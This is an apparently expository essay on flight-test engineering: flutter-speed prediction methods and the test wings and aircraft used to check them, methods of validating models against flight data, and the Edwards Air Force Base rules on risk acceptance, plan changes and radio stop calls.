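It comes from a standard algebraic test of whether a system's vibrations die away. F is positive while both modes are stable and zero when either β reaches zero. For light damping and well-separated frequencies it simplifies to roughly

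$$F \approx (\omega_2^2-\omega_1^2)^2\,\frac{\beta_1\beta_2}{(\beta_1+\beta_2)^2}$$

So F shrinks as the frequencies approach each other, even if neither vibration has begun to lose damping. In principle this gives an earlier warning than damping does. Engineers fit a quadratic in the dynamic pressure q,

$$F = f_0+f_1q+f_2q^2$$

find where it reaches zero, and convert that pressure into an airspeed. The derivation assumes that exactly two modes take part, although later researchers extended it to one and three, and the team has to observe both modes clearly.

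Two other methods rely on curve fitting. The envelope method uses the outline of a decaying vibration over a time window of length t_max. Engineers calculate the average time in the window, weighted by the height of the outline, and take its inverse as a shape parameter, S. At zero damping the outline is flat, so the average time is half the window and S equals 2/t_max. Engineers fit S as a quadratic in airspeed and look for the speed at which it reaches 2/t_max. The ARMA method (autoregressive moving average, a statistical model of a signal over time) needs only the response to turbulence. From that response, engineers calculate a stability measure similar to F and again fit a quadratic.

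### The flutterometer

All these methods extrapolate from flight data without a model of the particular aircraft. In *Flutterometer* (2000), NASA researchers Lind and Brenner started instead with a computer model of the aircraft and used flight data to estimate how wrong the model might be.

Suppose the model contains a stiffness K₀, which could be off by 10 percent. The engineers replace it with

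$$K = K_0(1+0.1\,\Delta), \qquad -1\le\Delta\le 1$$

This describes a whole family of possible aircraft, each with its own flutter speed, and the lowest of those speeds is the worst case. A real model has many uncertain quantities, and nobody could try every combination. The flutterometer therefore uses a measure from control theory, the structured singular value:

$$\mu(P)=\frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta):\det(I-P\Delta)=0\}}$$

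P is the model, and Δ now contains all possible errors, scaled so that 1 is the largest error the engineers allow. The denominator is the size of the smallest error that makes the aircraft unstable. If that size is 2, then μ is 0.5 and no permitted error causes flutter. The software raises the speed in the model until μ reaches 1 and reports that speed as the worst-case flutter speed.

The flight data determine how much error to allow. At each test point, the software compares the aircraft's measured response to the exciter with the range of responses the family of models could produce. If the measurement lies outside that range, the software increases the allowed error until the range includes the measurement. It calculates the worst-case speed only after this check. Some safe-exploration algorithms also act on the worst value in an uncertainty band.

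Lind and Brenner tried this on a simulated F/A-18 fighter at Mach 1.2. They gave the model too much damping and left out the weight lost from burning fuel. The software widened its allowance for damping errors from about 15 to 21 percent, and its estimates stayed on the safe side of the true limit. Damping trends showed little until the 17th minute, when the aircraft was already approaching flutter. The test was favourable because the uncertainty description covered the kinds of error they had introduced. The worst case is calculated only within the family of models, and a different kind of modelling error could put the real aircraft outside that family.

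### The Aerostructures Test Wing, 2001

Teams had used most of these methods in flight tests but had rarely flown close to flutter, so nobody knew how accurate the predictions were. In 2001 NASA flew a small wing, the Aerostructures Test Wing, until it broke. The wing was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds, and was made of fibreglass, carbon fibre and foam. An F-15 fighter carried it on a fixture beneath the fuselage, and its designers had made sure it would flutter at a speed the F-15 could safely reach. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compares five methods using the results.

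The wing flew 21 test points on four flights, at Mach 0.50 to 0.83 and 10,000 to 20,000 feet. At each point, the crew recorded the wing's response to turbulence for 30 seconds. Patches on the wing then shook it for 60 seconds at frequencies from 5 to 35 cycles per second. On the last flight, the wing fluttered and broke up at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, at about 460 knots equivalent airspeed, which is the sea-level speed with the same dynamic pressure. In a companion paper, *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer*, Lind (2003) adds that the F-15 was accelerating from one test point to the next at the time, the phase Kehoe had singled out in 1995.

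The bending mode was the one that lost its damping, but the engineers could barely detect it above the noise at several test points. They got only 15 usable damping estimates from the 21 points, with one each at Mach 0.60 and 0.65. The damping showed no decline until the wing was near 350 knots, or at least 375 knots according to the companion paper. By then the wing had reached 58 to 66 percent of the dynamic pressure at which it broke. The frequencies provided no earlier sign of flutter because they did not appear to merge until very close to it, which removed the main advantage of the Zimmerman-Weissenburger margin.

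Lind first made a separate prediction for each Mach number from three test points at different altitudes. The speeds are in feet per second. A dash means the fitted curve gave a negative or imaginary speed, as in the invented example with no real solution.

| Mach | Damping | Zimmerman-Weissenburger | Envelope | ARMA | Flutterometer | "True" speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | – | 732 | 591 | 652 | 660 |
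| 0.60 | 657 | – | 696 | 715 | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | – | – | – | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | – | – | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | – | 843 | 837 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 884 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

The four curve-fitting methods failed or gave scattered estimates at low Mach numbers, where there were often too few good measurements to fit a quadratic. At Mach 0.65, three of them gave no estimate and the fourth gave almost four times the "true" flutter speed. By Mach 0.80, all four were within 2 percent of it. The flutterometer gave an estimate in every case, always slightly too low.

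The table makes the flutterometer look better than the evidence justifies. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.80, and Lind derived the other "true" speeds from a model and assumptions about the wing's behaviour. The flutterometer also relies on a model, so it can be expected to agree with those speeds.

The differences in the last row are also larger than they look, because at a fixed Mach number, speed in feet per second changes with altitude only as the speed of sound does. In a standard atmosphere, the true flutter speed of 871 feet per second at Mach 0.80 corresponds to about 464 knots equivalent airspeed, and the flutterometer's estimate of 852 to about 413. The damping method's 882 corresponds to about 496 knots and the ARMA method's 886 to about 508, so both were 7 to 9 percent too high. Dividing either estimate by 1.15 would have put it below the true flutter speed, but this row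 had the best data.

Lind also predicted the flutter speed at 10,000 feet after every test point, using all the data collected so far. Below 350 knots, the curve-fitting methods gave widely scattered predictions and sometimes no prediction at all. Above 350 knots, they converged on 460 knots, and damping extrapolation and the Zimmerman-Weissenburger margin did particularly well. The flutterometer's estimate dropped slightly after the first test point and then stayed the same.

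That estimate was about 405 knots, 12 percent below the actual flutter speed. It stayed there because the engineers let the uncertainty grow but never shrink and didn't correct the underlying model. At the Mach 0.60 test point at 20,000 feet, the software had to allow for errors of 4 percent in stiffness, 2 percent in the aerodynamic forces and 73 percent in structural damping. The two smaller errors mattered most because flutter speed depends mainly on stiffness and aerodynamic forces. Together, the three allowances lowered the model's flutter speed from 445 to 405 knots.

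Lind attributes much of the remaining caution to the model, which predicted too low a flutter speed even before the software added any uncertainty. The experiment therefore did not show whether the flutterometer would still have predicted a speed below the true one if the model's prediction had been too high. The wing's first computer model would have been a harder test, because small changes in mass caused very large changes in its predicted flutter speed, but the team replaced it with one that used frequencies from ground vibration tests.

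Lind proposes combining the methods. A team would rely on the flutterometer at low speed, where damping is little help in predicting flutter, and expand the envelope until the test points approach the worst-case speed. It would then rely more on damping and the other flight-data methods to find the actual flutter speed, and proceed "with extreme caution".

The handover would have worked on this wing, because damping began to fall at 350 to 375 knots and there was a trend to follow by the flutterometer's worst-case speed of 405 knots. On another aircraft, damping might still be flat at the worst-case speed, and the team would have to stop there or go on without a useful prediction. The data that support the proposal are also the data it was based on, and they come from one small wing, so they are limited evidence that it would work on other aircraft.

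### The FLIPASED flights and later work

In 2023 the EU-funded FLIPASED project repeated the exercise on a complete aircraft, a 70-kilogram jet-powered drone with a 7-metre wingspan. One of its sets of wings was flexible enough to flutter within the drone's speed range. *Flutter Flight Testing* (Soal, Schwochow and colleagues, 2024) describes how an onboard computer tracked the damping during flight. The computer used the drone's response to natural turbulence, with no exciter, and sent a new estimate to the ground every two seconds.

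The first computer model predicted flutter at 46 metres per second, with the two wings vibrating in opposite directions. Before flying close to that speed, the team used data from ground vibration tests and early flights to correct the model, which then predicted flutter at 56 metres per second, with the wings vibrating together.

The pilots raised the speed from 44 to 52 metres per second in steps of 2, and then to 54 in steps of 1. Over that range, the damping of the critical torsion mode fell from 3.3 to 0.4 percent. The team expected flutter between 56 and 58 metres per second from this trend. A later version of the simulation predicted flutter at 52, though the drone had already flown safely at that speed. After flights with an active control system that suppressed the flutter, the team switched the system off and flew toward the speed at which it expected flutter. As the drone approached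 56 metres per second, its wings began to oscillate strongly and suffered structural damage.

The result agrees well with the prediction, but it can't show which estimate was best. The air was so rough that the pilots couldn't hold the speed to within 3 metres per second. A straight line through the first and last damping values would have given an estimate of about 55 metres per second, which fits the result just as well. Soal and colleagues also can't say whether the vibration had levelled off or was still growing when the wings gave way.

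Measurement has clearly improved. The team got damping values with error estimates while the drone was in the air, and the errors became smaller near flutter because the critical mode was vibrating strongly. These flights don't test prediction from far below the limit, because the slowest point in the series was already at almost 80 percent of the speed at which the wings failed.

Other researchers are working on that problem, often by studying the quality of the damping estimates. Süelözgen and Wüstenhagen (2019), in *Operational Modal Analysis for Simulated Flight Flutter Test of an Unconventional Aircraft*, applied a worst-case calculation like the flutterometer's to a simulation of FLEXOP, the predecessor of the FLIPASED drone. Dessena (2025), in *Damping Identification Sensitivity in Flutter Speed Estimation*, examines how damping errors affect the predicted flutter speed. *Physics-constrained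 identification of near-flutter aeroelastic damping from finite records* (2026) is about estimating damping from limited stretches of data.

Short records matter because flight conditions have to stay nearly constant during each one. The FLIPASED computer updated its estimate every two seconds, but each estimate covered the previous 40 seconds of flight. During an acceleration, most of those data would come from lower speeds, where the damping was higher.

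## Comparing each result with the model before the next point

Engineers predict loads, attitudes and responses to the controls as well as flutter speeds. After each test point, they have to decide whether the measurements agree with the predictions well enough for the crew to fly the next one. The rule for this decision is called a continuation criterion, and the team writes it before the flight, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad reading.

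### A predicted value and a tolerance

A typical continuation criterion has a predicted value, a tolerance, and an action the team must take if the measurement falls outside the tolerance. *Outcome-Based Framework for Online Model Validation and Risk Awareness* (Jurado and McGehee, 2022) gives the example of a steady-heading sideslip in a T-38C, a twin-jet trainer. The pilot holds the rudder to one side and banks slightly the other way, so the aircraft travels a little sideways without turning. Sideslip is the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, seen from above. Engineers in the control room plot the measured angle over the simulator's prediction, with a tolerance of 2 degrees either way. If the measurement falls outside the tolerance, the team may have to review the data after the flight before moving on to the next condition.

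A stop criterion, by contrast, applies during the manoeuvre. Suppose the simulator predicts 8 degrees of sideslip and the pilot must break off at 15. If the aircraft settles at 11 degrees, the pilot can safely finish the manoeuvre and collect the data, but the team can't fly the next point until it has investigated why the sideslip was 3 degrees more than predicted.

Teams used to fix their predictions and tolerances during planning. The most advanced teams now run the simulator during the flight, using the aircraft's actual speed and altitude. This should save some of the data that, according to Harp and colleagues, engineers throw away, because the simulator can still give a prediction for a manoeuvre flown slightly off its planned speed.

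### What a 2-degree tolerance leaves out

Jurado and McGehee, who both held senior posts in US Air Force flight-test squadrons, object that teams set these tolerances by organisational habit. No aircraft matches its model exactly, so a team has to accept some difference. But nobody has shown that the risk of losing control becomes too high at a difference of 2 degrees.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. If we ignore the ailerons, the sideslip settles where the turning effect of the rudder balances the aircraft's tendency to swing its nose back into the airflow:

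$$\beta \approx \frac{k\,\delta_r}{C_{n\beta}}$$

Here β is the sideslip, δ_r the rudder angle, k the effectiveness of the rudder and C_nβ the strength of the aircraft's tendency to swing back. Suppose again that the simulator predicts 8 degrees of sideslip and the aircraft settles at 10. The rudder may be 25 percent more effective than predicted, which a pilot can probably get used to. Or C_nβ may be 20 percent lower than predicted, which gives the same 10 degrees but weakens the tendency that stops the aircraft from swinging sideways out of control. That tendency had also weakened when Apt turned the X-2 near Mach 3.

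An aircraft can also pass the test when it shouldn't. If the rudder and C_nβ are both 20 percent weaker than predicted, the two errors cancel, and the sideslip is still exactly the predicted 8 degrees.

### The knowledge envelope

Jurado and McGehee propose an alternative that starts from work that flight-control software designers already do. A simulator contains curves that describe the aircraft's stability, such as how strongly the nose swings back at each angle of sideslip. The real curves will differ somewhat, so the designers distort the ones in the simulator, simulate the test manoeuvres with each distorted version, and record whether the simulated aircraft stayed under control.

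In the simplest case, the designers distort a single curve by shifting it and rotating it slightly. Each variant is one point on a chart, with the shift on one axis and the rotation on the other. The designers draw a boundary between the variants that behaved acceptably and those that lost control. Jurado and McGehee call the acceptable region the knowledge envelope.

During the flight test, engineers estimate the real aircraft's stability curve from its measured motion. They then look for the shift and rotation that would turn the simulator's curve into the measured one:

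$$t_i = R_\theta\, n_i + b + \varepsilon$$

In this equation, n_i is a point on the simulator's curve, t_i is the matching point estimated in flight, R_θ is a rotation by the angle θ, b is the shift, and ε is random measurement error. The software picks the θ and b that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the two sets of points. From the remaining scatter, it calculates an ellipse of uncertainty around the estimate. If the whole ellipse lies inside the knowledge envelope, the aircraft resembles variants that stayed under control in simulation, and the team can continue.

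This would distinguish the two aircraft that both settled at 10 degrees, if the engineers can measure C_nβ by itself. A steady sideslip gives only the ratio of k to C_nβ, so they also need data from when the aircraft is swinging into or out of the sideslip. Jurado and McGehee write that methods for estimating such quantities in flight are well proven but seldom used in control rooms.

### Three simulated aircraft

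Jurado and McGehee tried their method on three simulated flights of a fighter-sized aircraft, each set up so that the sideslip would differ from the prediction by more than 2 degrees. The usual criterion would not have distinguished between them.

On the first flight, the simulator's curve matched the data best when rotated by about −0.1 degrees and shifted by about −1 unit. The ellipse, drawn to contain the true values with 99.9 percent probability, was well inside the knowledge envelope. The sideslip was off by more than the tolerance, but the designers had already simulated similar aircraft, which had stayed under control.

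On the second, the rotation was about 0.03 degrees and the shift about −2 units. The estimate was inside the envelope, but part of the 99.9 percent ellipse around it was outside. Jurado and McGehee conclude that there was at least a 0.01 percent probability that the aircraft was one of the variants that lost control. This doesn't match the ellipse, which leaves a 0.1 percent probability outside it. Strictly, 0.1 percent would also be wrong, because it covers every direction, and in most directions the aircraft might still be inside the envelope. If the errors are normally distributed and a straight boundary just touches the ellipse, about 0.01 percent of the probability lies beyond the boundary. The figure may come from this calculation, but Jurado and McGehee don't show it.

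On the third flight, the best fit had a rotation of about 0.12 degrees and a shift of about 1.5 units. Again the estimate was inside the boundary and the ellipse crossed it. But this time no combination of shift and rotation reproduced the shape of the measured curve. Engineers can detect this with a standard statistical test for lack of fit, or by noticing that the ellipse grows during the manoeuvre. No one had simulated an aircraft like this, so the team had no valid prediction for it and could conclude very little from the estimate's position on the chart.

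I-beam-like precision in the percentages shouldn't hide how much they assume.

They cover errors in the measurements, but they depend on the simulator being right about which variants lose control. Loss of control usually involves separated airflow, which engineers predicted badly on the HL-10. A measured curve extends only as far as the pilot has flown, so data up to 10 degrees of sideslip can't rule out a sudden change at 15. A real aircraft also has many stability curves. Shifting and rotating just ten of them gives at least twenty quantities to vary, so designers can simulate only a small fraction of the combinations.

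The test cases also favored the method. In all three, the usual criterion would have raised an alarm, and the new method classified the alarms. Jurado and McGehee did not simulate the case in which two errors cancel and keep the aircraft within 2 degrees of its prediction, which is where a better criterion could save a crew. The 99.9 percent level is a convention, like the 2-degree limit, but it describes risk, so a team can argue about whether it is strict enough.

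### The X-56A

NASA made these comparisons when it flew the X-56A, a remotely piloted flying wing with a 28-foot span and a maximum takeoff weight of 525 pounds. When the aircraft had its most flexible wings fitted, its rapid up-and-down pitching could combine with the bending of the wings, which is called body freedom flutter. An active controller suppressed the flutter by moving flaps along the trailing edge.

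Lockheed Martin built two X-56A aircraft for the Air Force Research Laboratory and lost one on its first takeoff with flexible wings. NASA flew the other. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes 31 flights in which the team raised the speed from 60 to 120 knots, past the point where the aircraft would flutter without its controller.

The team ran the same checks at each new speed. First, the outer flaps jolted the aircraft for a quarter of a second, and engineers in the control room estimated the damping with the controller running, which had to be above 4 percent. The pilot then tried climbs, descents and banked turns to see whether the aircraft was pleasant enough to fly. Next, the flight computer added a mixture of small oscillations to the control signals, and after the flight, engineers calculated how close the controller was to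 instability. They required a gain margin of more than 3 decibels, meaning the strength of the control response could change by a factor of about 1.4, and a phase margin of more than 30 degrees, or a twelfth of a cycle of delay. They also estimated both margins for the next speed. If either margin was too low at the current speed, or was expected to be at the next, they retuned the controller before going on. A final set of oscillations provided data for the models.

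Each of these criteria sets a minimum for a measured quantity that falls to zero at instability, so an aircraft that passes still has some margin before instability. Unlike the sideslip tolerance, the criteria don't depend on agreement with a prediction. Choosing 4 percent rather than 3 or 6 is still a judgement.

Before the flights, engineers had built a model with 325 state variables from the physics of the structure and the airflow. From the flight data, the team fitted much smaller models that contained only the pitching motion and two wing vibrations. They used the small models to calculate the Zimmerman-Weissenburger flutter margin, then extrapolated it to zero to predict the flutter speed. The prediction was far off when they had data only from low speeds, but it improved as the aircraft flew faster. At 10 knots below the actual flutter speed, it was accurate to within 1 knot.

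The speed went up in steps of 10 knots, then 5 knots once the predicted flutter speed was within 10 knots. Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel and 114 with a lot. The flutter margin worked better here than at low speed on the Aerostructures Test Wing, probably because the two frequencies converged early; they were already close by about 100 knots.

To check the flutter speed directly, the team briefly suspended the controller. The flaps jolted the aircraft and then froze, at first for one oscillation and later for three or four, before the controller took over again. About 2 knots past the flutter speed, the third oscillation was approaching the test limits, and the team did not fly any faster in these tests. With the controller on, the team continued to 120 knots.

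### Where the X-56A's models were wrong

The first flights showed that the wind-tunnel data underestimated pitch stiffness, which is how strongly the aircraft resists a change in angle of attack. Airflow computations agreed better with the flights, so the engineers adjusted the wind-tunnel tables to match the computed values. Ouellette and Valdez (2020), in *Generation and Calibration of Linear Models of Aircraft with Highly Coupled Aeroelastic and Flight Dynamics*, found that the resulting model matched the flight data extremely well at low speed but had clear errors close to flutter. Pitch damping seemed to fall faster with speed in flight than in the model, and the model did not reproduce a change in wing-bending damping.

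*Lessons from Modeling Flexible Aircraft for Active Flutter Suppression* (Ouellette, 2019) describes an attempt to fix the large model by adjusting 58 of its parameters to fit flight data. The fit improved, but the model's flutter speed was still too high, which is dangerous because the aircraft could flutter at a speed predicted to be safe. Some of the corrections were also large, and no single set worked across the whole envelope.

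The simulator also predicted that the aircraft would need a higher speed to raise its nose at takeoff than it actually did. On the real aircraft, opening the throttle reduced the load on the main wheels by roughly 40 percent of the added thrust, which the simulator didn't reproduce. The higher speed irritated the pilots, so engineers changed the training simulator's ground effect, the way air forces change near the runway. Ouellette notes that this change didn't reflect the real physics and made simulated landings slightly less accurate.

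Turbulence also surprised the pilots, who found it more stressful than the simulated turbulence of about the same strength they had practised in. The standard turbulence model mostly moves an aircraft as a rigid body, but the real air also shook the wings at higher frequencies.

The team never explained some mismatches. In one manoeuvre, for example, the left outer flap moved as the actuator model predicted but the right one did not. Grauer and Boucher (2020), in *System Identification of Flexible Aircraft*, avoided the problem by using measured flap positions in their analysis instead of modelled ones. This worked well for their purpose but did not correct the actuator model.

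### Adjusting a model until it agrees

Engineers can make a model fit almost any data if it has enough adjustable numbers. In the invented example from the previous section, a quadratic fitted to three damping readings, the last at 380 knots, predicts flutter at 481 knots. It also predicts 3.25 percent damping at 400 knots. The crew flies that point and the engineers measure 2.9 percent. If the tolerance is half a percentage point, the aircraft passes.

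The engineers may still decide to add a cubic term so that the curve goes through all four readings. The estimated flutter speed then drops by 46 knots, to about 435, even though the latest reading was well inside the tolerance. But the perfect fit is no evidence for the new curve, because a cubic can go through any four such readings. The next measurement, at 410 knots, is more useful because the cubic predicts about 2.3 percent there and the quadratic about 2.9.

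The X-56A team had this problem on a far larger scale. Ouellette says the full model had about 15,000 parameters, more than anyone could determine from flight data. To correct the model's air forces, the engineers divided the aircraft's surface into panels and gave each panel its own correction factor. There were many more panels than measured values, so the model could always be made to match the measurements exactly. Ouellette and Valdez therefore looked for the smallest corrections that produced this match, and added a penalty for large differences between the corrections of neighbouring panels. They warn that overcorrecting can make a model less accurate.

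Tuning cannot correct every error because, as Ouellette puts it, engineers "cannot tune to match physics not in the model". The airflow model left out friction between the air and the surface, so no choice of correction factors could represent it. If engineers tune such a model to match a measurement that depends mainly on friction, they get the right number for the wrong reason and will probably make other predictions less accurate.

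One safeguard is to test the model on data that was not used to update it. The X-56A team used one set of test oscillations to update the model and a different set, from the checks on the controller, to check the update. This tests the model only at speeds the aircraft has reached, so a model that passes at 90 knots can still be wrong at 110.

Another is to analyse the same flight in several ways. Grauer and Boucher estimated the aircraft's stability values by three methods, and the results agreed better with one another than with the wind-tunnel results or the computed predictions. But all three methods used largely the same description of the aircraft's structure, so an error in that description would affect the stability estimates. For two of the methods, Grauer and Boucher also chose which quantities to include by trial and error, until the estimates began to look reasonable compared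 with the predictions. That is understandable with so many unknowns, but it biases the flight results toward the predictions they are supposed to check. For the third method, they used statistical tests to choose the quantities, which reduces this bias.

### When to correct the model and when to stop

A mismatch doesn't always need to stop a programme. The team has good grounds to continue if it can find the cause, correct the model, and then correctly predict something it did not use to make the correction. The HL-10's oversensitive controls were such a case. The X-56A's pitch stiffness is also a fairly good example, because flight data and computed airflow supported the same correction.

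The team should halt if no reasonable version of the model fits the results, as in the third simulated flight. Without a model that fits, the team has no prediction for the next point, and taking a smaller step wouldn't give it one. While halted, the crew goes no further out, but it can still repeat points inside the cleared envelope to look for the cause of the mismatch.

Decisions are harder when a team knows its model is partly wrong. The X-56A team kept going with a large model that predicted too high a flutter speed. This was reasonable because the aircraft had nobody on board, and the team measured the damping and control margins at every speed and had a separate flutter estimate from the flight data. Ouellette judged the models good enough for designing the controller once the team knew how large the errors were. The team learned the size of the errors from flight data, after finding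 that the worst-case calculation behind the flutterometer took too much computing time with so many parameters.

Without a measured warning of that kind, the same model error would be a reason to stop. A wing may stall with little change in the readings beforehand, so the crew depends much more on the predicted stall angle. Gulfstream's prediction for the G650 was too high. When there is little warning, an unexplained result that is less safe than predicted should halt the expansion, even if the difference is small.

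Correcting a model usually takes less time and money than stopping a programme, so a team under schedule pressure will tend to find corrections convincing. The team can guard against this by deciding before the flight what will count as an explanation, and by writing down the corrected model's prediction before the crew flies the next point. Whoever has the authority to halt can then compare the result with a prediction that nobody could adjust afterwards.

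Sometimes a model is wrong because of how engineers built it rather than because of any one number in it. After the X-56A flights, Ouellette and Valdez changed how they combined structural, wind-tunnel and airflow data, but still used only the kinds of information available before a flight. A better method of building models could improve predictions for the next aircraft, which tuned correction factors can't do. But Ouellette and Valdez already knew how the X-56A had behaved when they made the changes, so a proper test of the method requires another aircraft.

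Any correction to the model also changes its predictions for points the crew has already flown. Engineers should rerun those points in the new model, because a change that improves predictions in one part of the envelope can make them worse in another, as the ground-effect fix did for the X-56A's landings.

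## Who can stop a test and who can change the plan

At Edwards Air Force Base in California, the test team writes the plan for a flight test, an independent board decides how large the risk is, and a commander accepts that risk. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) collects the rules for the wing, the Air Force unit that runs tests at the base.

Suppose crews have cleared the invented aircraft from the earlier sections to 340 knots. The team now wants to reach the aircraft's design dive speed of 400 knots, using dives to gain the last of the speed.

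### Writing down what could go wrong

The team's safety plan consists mainly of hazard analyses, one for each hazard that the test creates or makes worse. The plan usually omits bird strikes because they can happen on any flight. Each analysis lists the hazard's causes and effects, mitigations that each address a particular cause or effect, and emergency actions in case the hazard occurs anyway.

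For the invented aircraft, one hazard is flutter, which could occur if damping falls faster than predicted. The mitigation might be a continuation criterion that requires the structures engineer to confirm that damping is above 3 percent before the crew goes to the next speed. The emergency action might be for the pilot to cut the power and slow down.

The Flight Test Safety Database's *Stall Characteristics*, from a collection that NASA hosts, covers a ground test of a parachute meant to pull an aircraft out of a stall or spin. The pilot accelerates down the runway, selects idle power at 60 to 80 knots, opens the parachute and then jettisons it. The aircraft could leave the runway if the parachute pulls the nose around or drags along the ground. Mitigations include a heavy aircraft, a forward centre of gravity and a crosswind below 5 knots. The test is rated high risk even though the aircraft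 never takes off.

Demsher asks for instructions that state who will act, when and how often, and that avoid phrases like "if able". An instruction that damping "shall be monitored" isn't good enough, because it doesn't say who must monitor it. Unclear limits are also dangerous, as the pitch limit was on the G650's fatal flight.

The team proposes a severity and a probability for each hazard, assuming that all mitigations are in place. The probability is mostly a judgement expressed in words, because test programmes can rarely calculate a meaningful figure for a new system. Some other organisations rate the risk before mitigation, so the same test could be rated "high" there and "medium" at Edwards.

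### Who sets the risk level and who accepts it

The safety review board has at least a chairperson, a technical reviewer and an operations reviewer. The operations reviewer has typically flown the aircraft type or done similar tests. Nobody on the board may have a financial, professional or reputational stake in the test, and the chairperson must also be outside the control of the organisation running the test.

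The board members review the hazards with the team, and the chairperson polls the members on the risk of each hazard and of the whole test. The overall risk level can't be lower than that of the worst hazard, but it can be higher, because the board also considers the team's experience, the complexity of the test and the chance of unforeseen problems. If the members can't agree, the chairperson decides. A member who disagrees must still sign, but can write a comment, which the commander has to read before approving the test.

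The board can recommend changes and assign questions that the team must answer, but it can't force anything into the plan. If the team rejects good advice, the board can still rate the risk higher and tell the commander why.

A test's risk level determines who must approve it. A squadron commander can approve a low-risk test, but a medium-risk test needs the group commander. A high-risk test needs the commander of the Air Force Test Center, who in 2024 delegated this power to the wing commander. If squadron commanders could set the risk level themselves, they could keep a dangerous test under their own authority by calling it low-risk. The commander expected to approve the test should not attend the board's meeting, except in extraordinary circumstances, to avoid influencing the rating. Commanders can refuse a test, attach conditions or pass the decision upward, but none of these changes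 the board's rating.

Suppose the board rates the invented aircraft's test points above 380 knots as high-risk and the rest as medium-risk. The group commander can approve the medium-risk points, but the wing commander must approve the high-risk ones.

Other organisations divide these powers differently. In the readiness checklist from Flight Test & Safety Consultants, a board decides whether the aircraft is ready. At Edwards, one named person makes the final decision, so it is easier to tell later who accepted the risk. NASA's Armstrong centre, also at Edwards, has its own safety review. For some remotely operated aircraft, either organisation's review can determine whether the aircraft needs a system to end its flight in an emergency.

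### Changing an approved plan

The team must follow the plan and its safety documents once the commander has signed them. The team can still ask for changes, and the approval needed depends on how far a change goes beyond what the board reviewed.

| Change to the safety plan | Typical case | Independent review | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A new hazard or a new type of test | Required | The commander for the highest risk level affected |
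| Minor | An adjustment within the reviewed scope | Not normally required | The squadron commander |
| Administrative | A clarification that doesn't affect how the crew flies the test | Not required | A test safety officer |

Hanging fuel tanks under the wings, for example, could change how the wings vibrate. That would probably introduce a new hazard, so the change would be major and the review would reopen.

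A squadron commander can approve a minor change even to a high-risk test, but the board's chairperson or the wing's safety office normally decides whether the change is minor, after consulting engineers about any effect on the test plan. Commanders can also approve minor changes in advance, but an independent safety officer must then agree that each one is minor. After a major change, the team can't assume that the advance approval still applies.

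A change that alters the risk level needs approval at the higher of the old and new levels, so a group commander can't take over a high-risk test by agreeing that it has become medium-risk.

On the day of the test, the crew may change the order of the test points if this doesn't affect safety or the required build-up, or move to another altitude to avoid cloud if that adds no danger. If the safety plan requires the 380-knot point before the 400-knot point, the crew may not reverse them without another safety review and an amendment.

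The system is less secure in how it treats supporting documents, such as predictions and the manufacturer's operating limits. The team can usually switch to a revised version without amending the plan, provided the revision introduces no new hazard and doesn't change the accepted risk. This saves a lot of repeated paperwork, but a limit can change without a new signature if the people revising the document miss a hazard. Demsher advises teams to agree with the board beforehand on which changes to the manufacturer's limits will require another board review.

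Most approvals last three years. If an approval runs out, testing must stop until the team has reviewed the hazards and lessons learned and the commander has signed again. If the team hasn't renewed the approval within another 12 months, it has to close the programme's test package. A new commander becomes responsible at once for risks that earlier commanders accepted, and must be told what those risks are.

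Under these rules, going from 340 to 400 knots requires a deliberate decision and a record of who accepted the risk and on what conditions. Silent extension can still happen, because the process begins only when somebody recognises that the test has changed.

### The control room and the radio

During the flight, telemetry sends measurements by radio to engineers in a control room. They must watch "safety-of-test" measurements during each test point and "safety-of-flight" measurements for the whole flight, including between points. If either type is unavailable, the test generally can't continue. A team needs to choose these labels carefully because a failure can happen between points. NASA's small test wing broke while the F-15 was accelerating from one point to the next. If a team labels its vibration sensors as safety-of-test only, this rule doesn't require anyone to watch them between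 points.

*Test Point Flow*, a short guide for test teams, sets out the radio calls for one test point. The crew reports that it is ready, and the control room clears it to the next speed and altitude. Once there, the crew says it is "on conditions". The control room replies "cleared to maneuver", and the pilot begins. Afterwards, either side can announce that the manoeuvre is complete or that the aircraft is recovering. The control room then declares the point complete and names the next one.

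The calls "hold" and "standby" are easy to confuse. According to *Flight Test Brevity Codes*, a list of standard calls, "hold" means that the crew should maintain its current conditions, so a crew told to hold at 400 knots keeps flying at 400 knots. "Standby" means only that the speaker has heard the message and will answer properly in a moment. Staying silent is a mistake, because the crew may think the radio has failed. During a countdown to something irreversible, the speaker should release the transmit button between numbers so that someone else can interrupt.

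The list gives "terminate", "abort" and "knock-it-off" the same meaning: stop the manoeuvre and take the corrective action agreed in the briefing. According to the list, people often disagree about these words, so each team has to settle their use before the flight. *Time Safety Margin* (Gray, 2016), a handbook by the chief test pilot of the Air Force's test pilot school, distinguishes two of them. A pilot "terminates" a test point that is going badly and "aborts" when the aircraft passes a preset limit.

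In the list's examples, the stop call can come from the control room or the test aircraft. The others repeat it with their own callsigns, and whoever made the call gives the reason. The advice is to speak up even at the risk of using the wrong word, which is sensible because a missed stop can lead to the loss of the aircraft, while an unnecessary one usually wastes one test point.

Restarting a test takes more authority than stopping one. If the aircraft suffers unexpected damage, passes a safety limit or behaves worse than predicted, the team must put the test on hold. An independent safety officer helps decide whether the event affects the safety of further testing and whether unrelated test points can go ahead. Once the team has suspended test points for safety, only the commander who approved them, or someone more senior, can let them resume.

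The rule requires a senior person to decide whether to resume testing. Before that decision, the team has to describe what happened and summarise the cause, but Demsher allows the cause to be a hypothesis, so testing can resume before anyone fully understands the fault.

### Time safety margin

In a dive, the aircraft keeps losing height while the pilot reacts to a stop call, so the height at which the pilot must begin to recover has to allow for that loss.

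Edwards adopted a standard way to calculate the allowance after David Cooley died there in 2009, when his F-22 fighter had too little height to recover from a supersonic dive following a test point. Until then, teams had relied heavily on pilots' experience and rules of thumb. One common rule for fighters limited the dive angle in degrees to the height in feet divided by 100, so a pilot at 4,500 feet could dive at up to 45 degrees.

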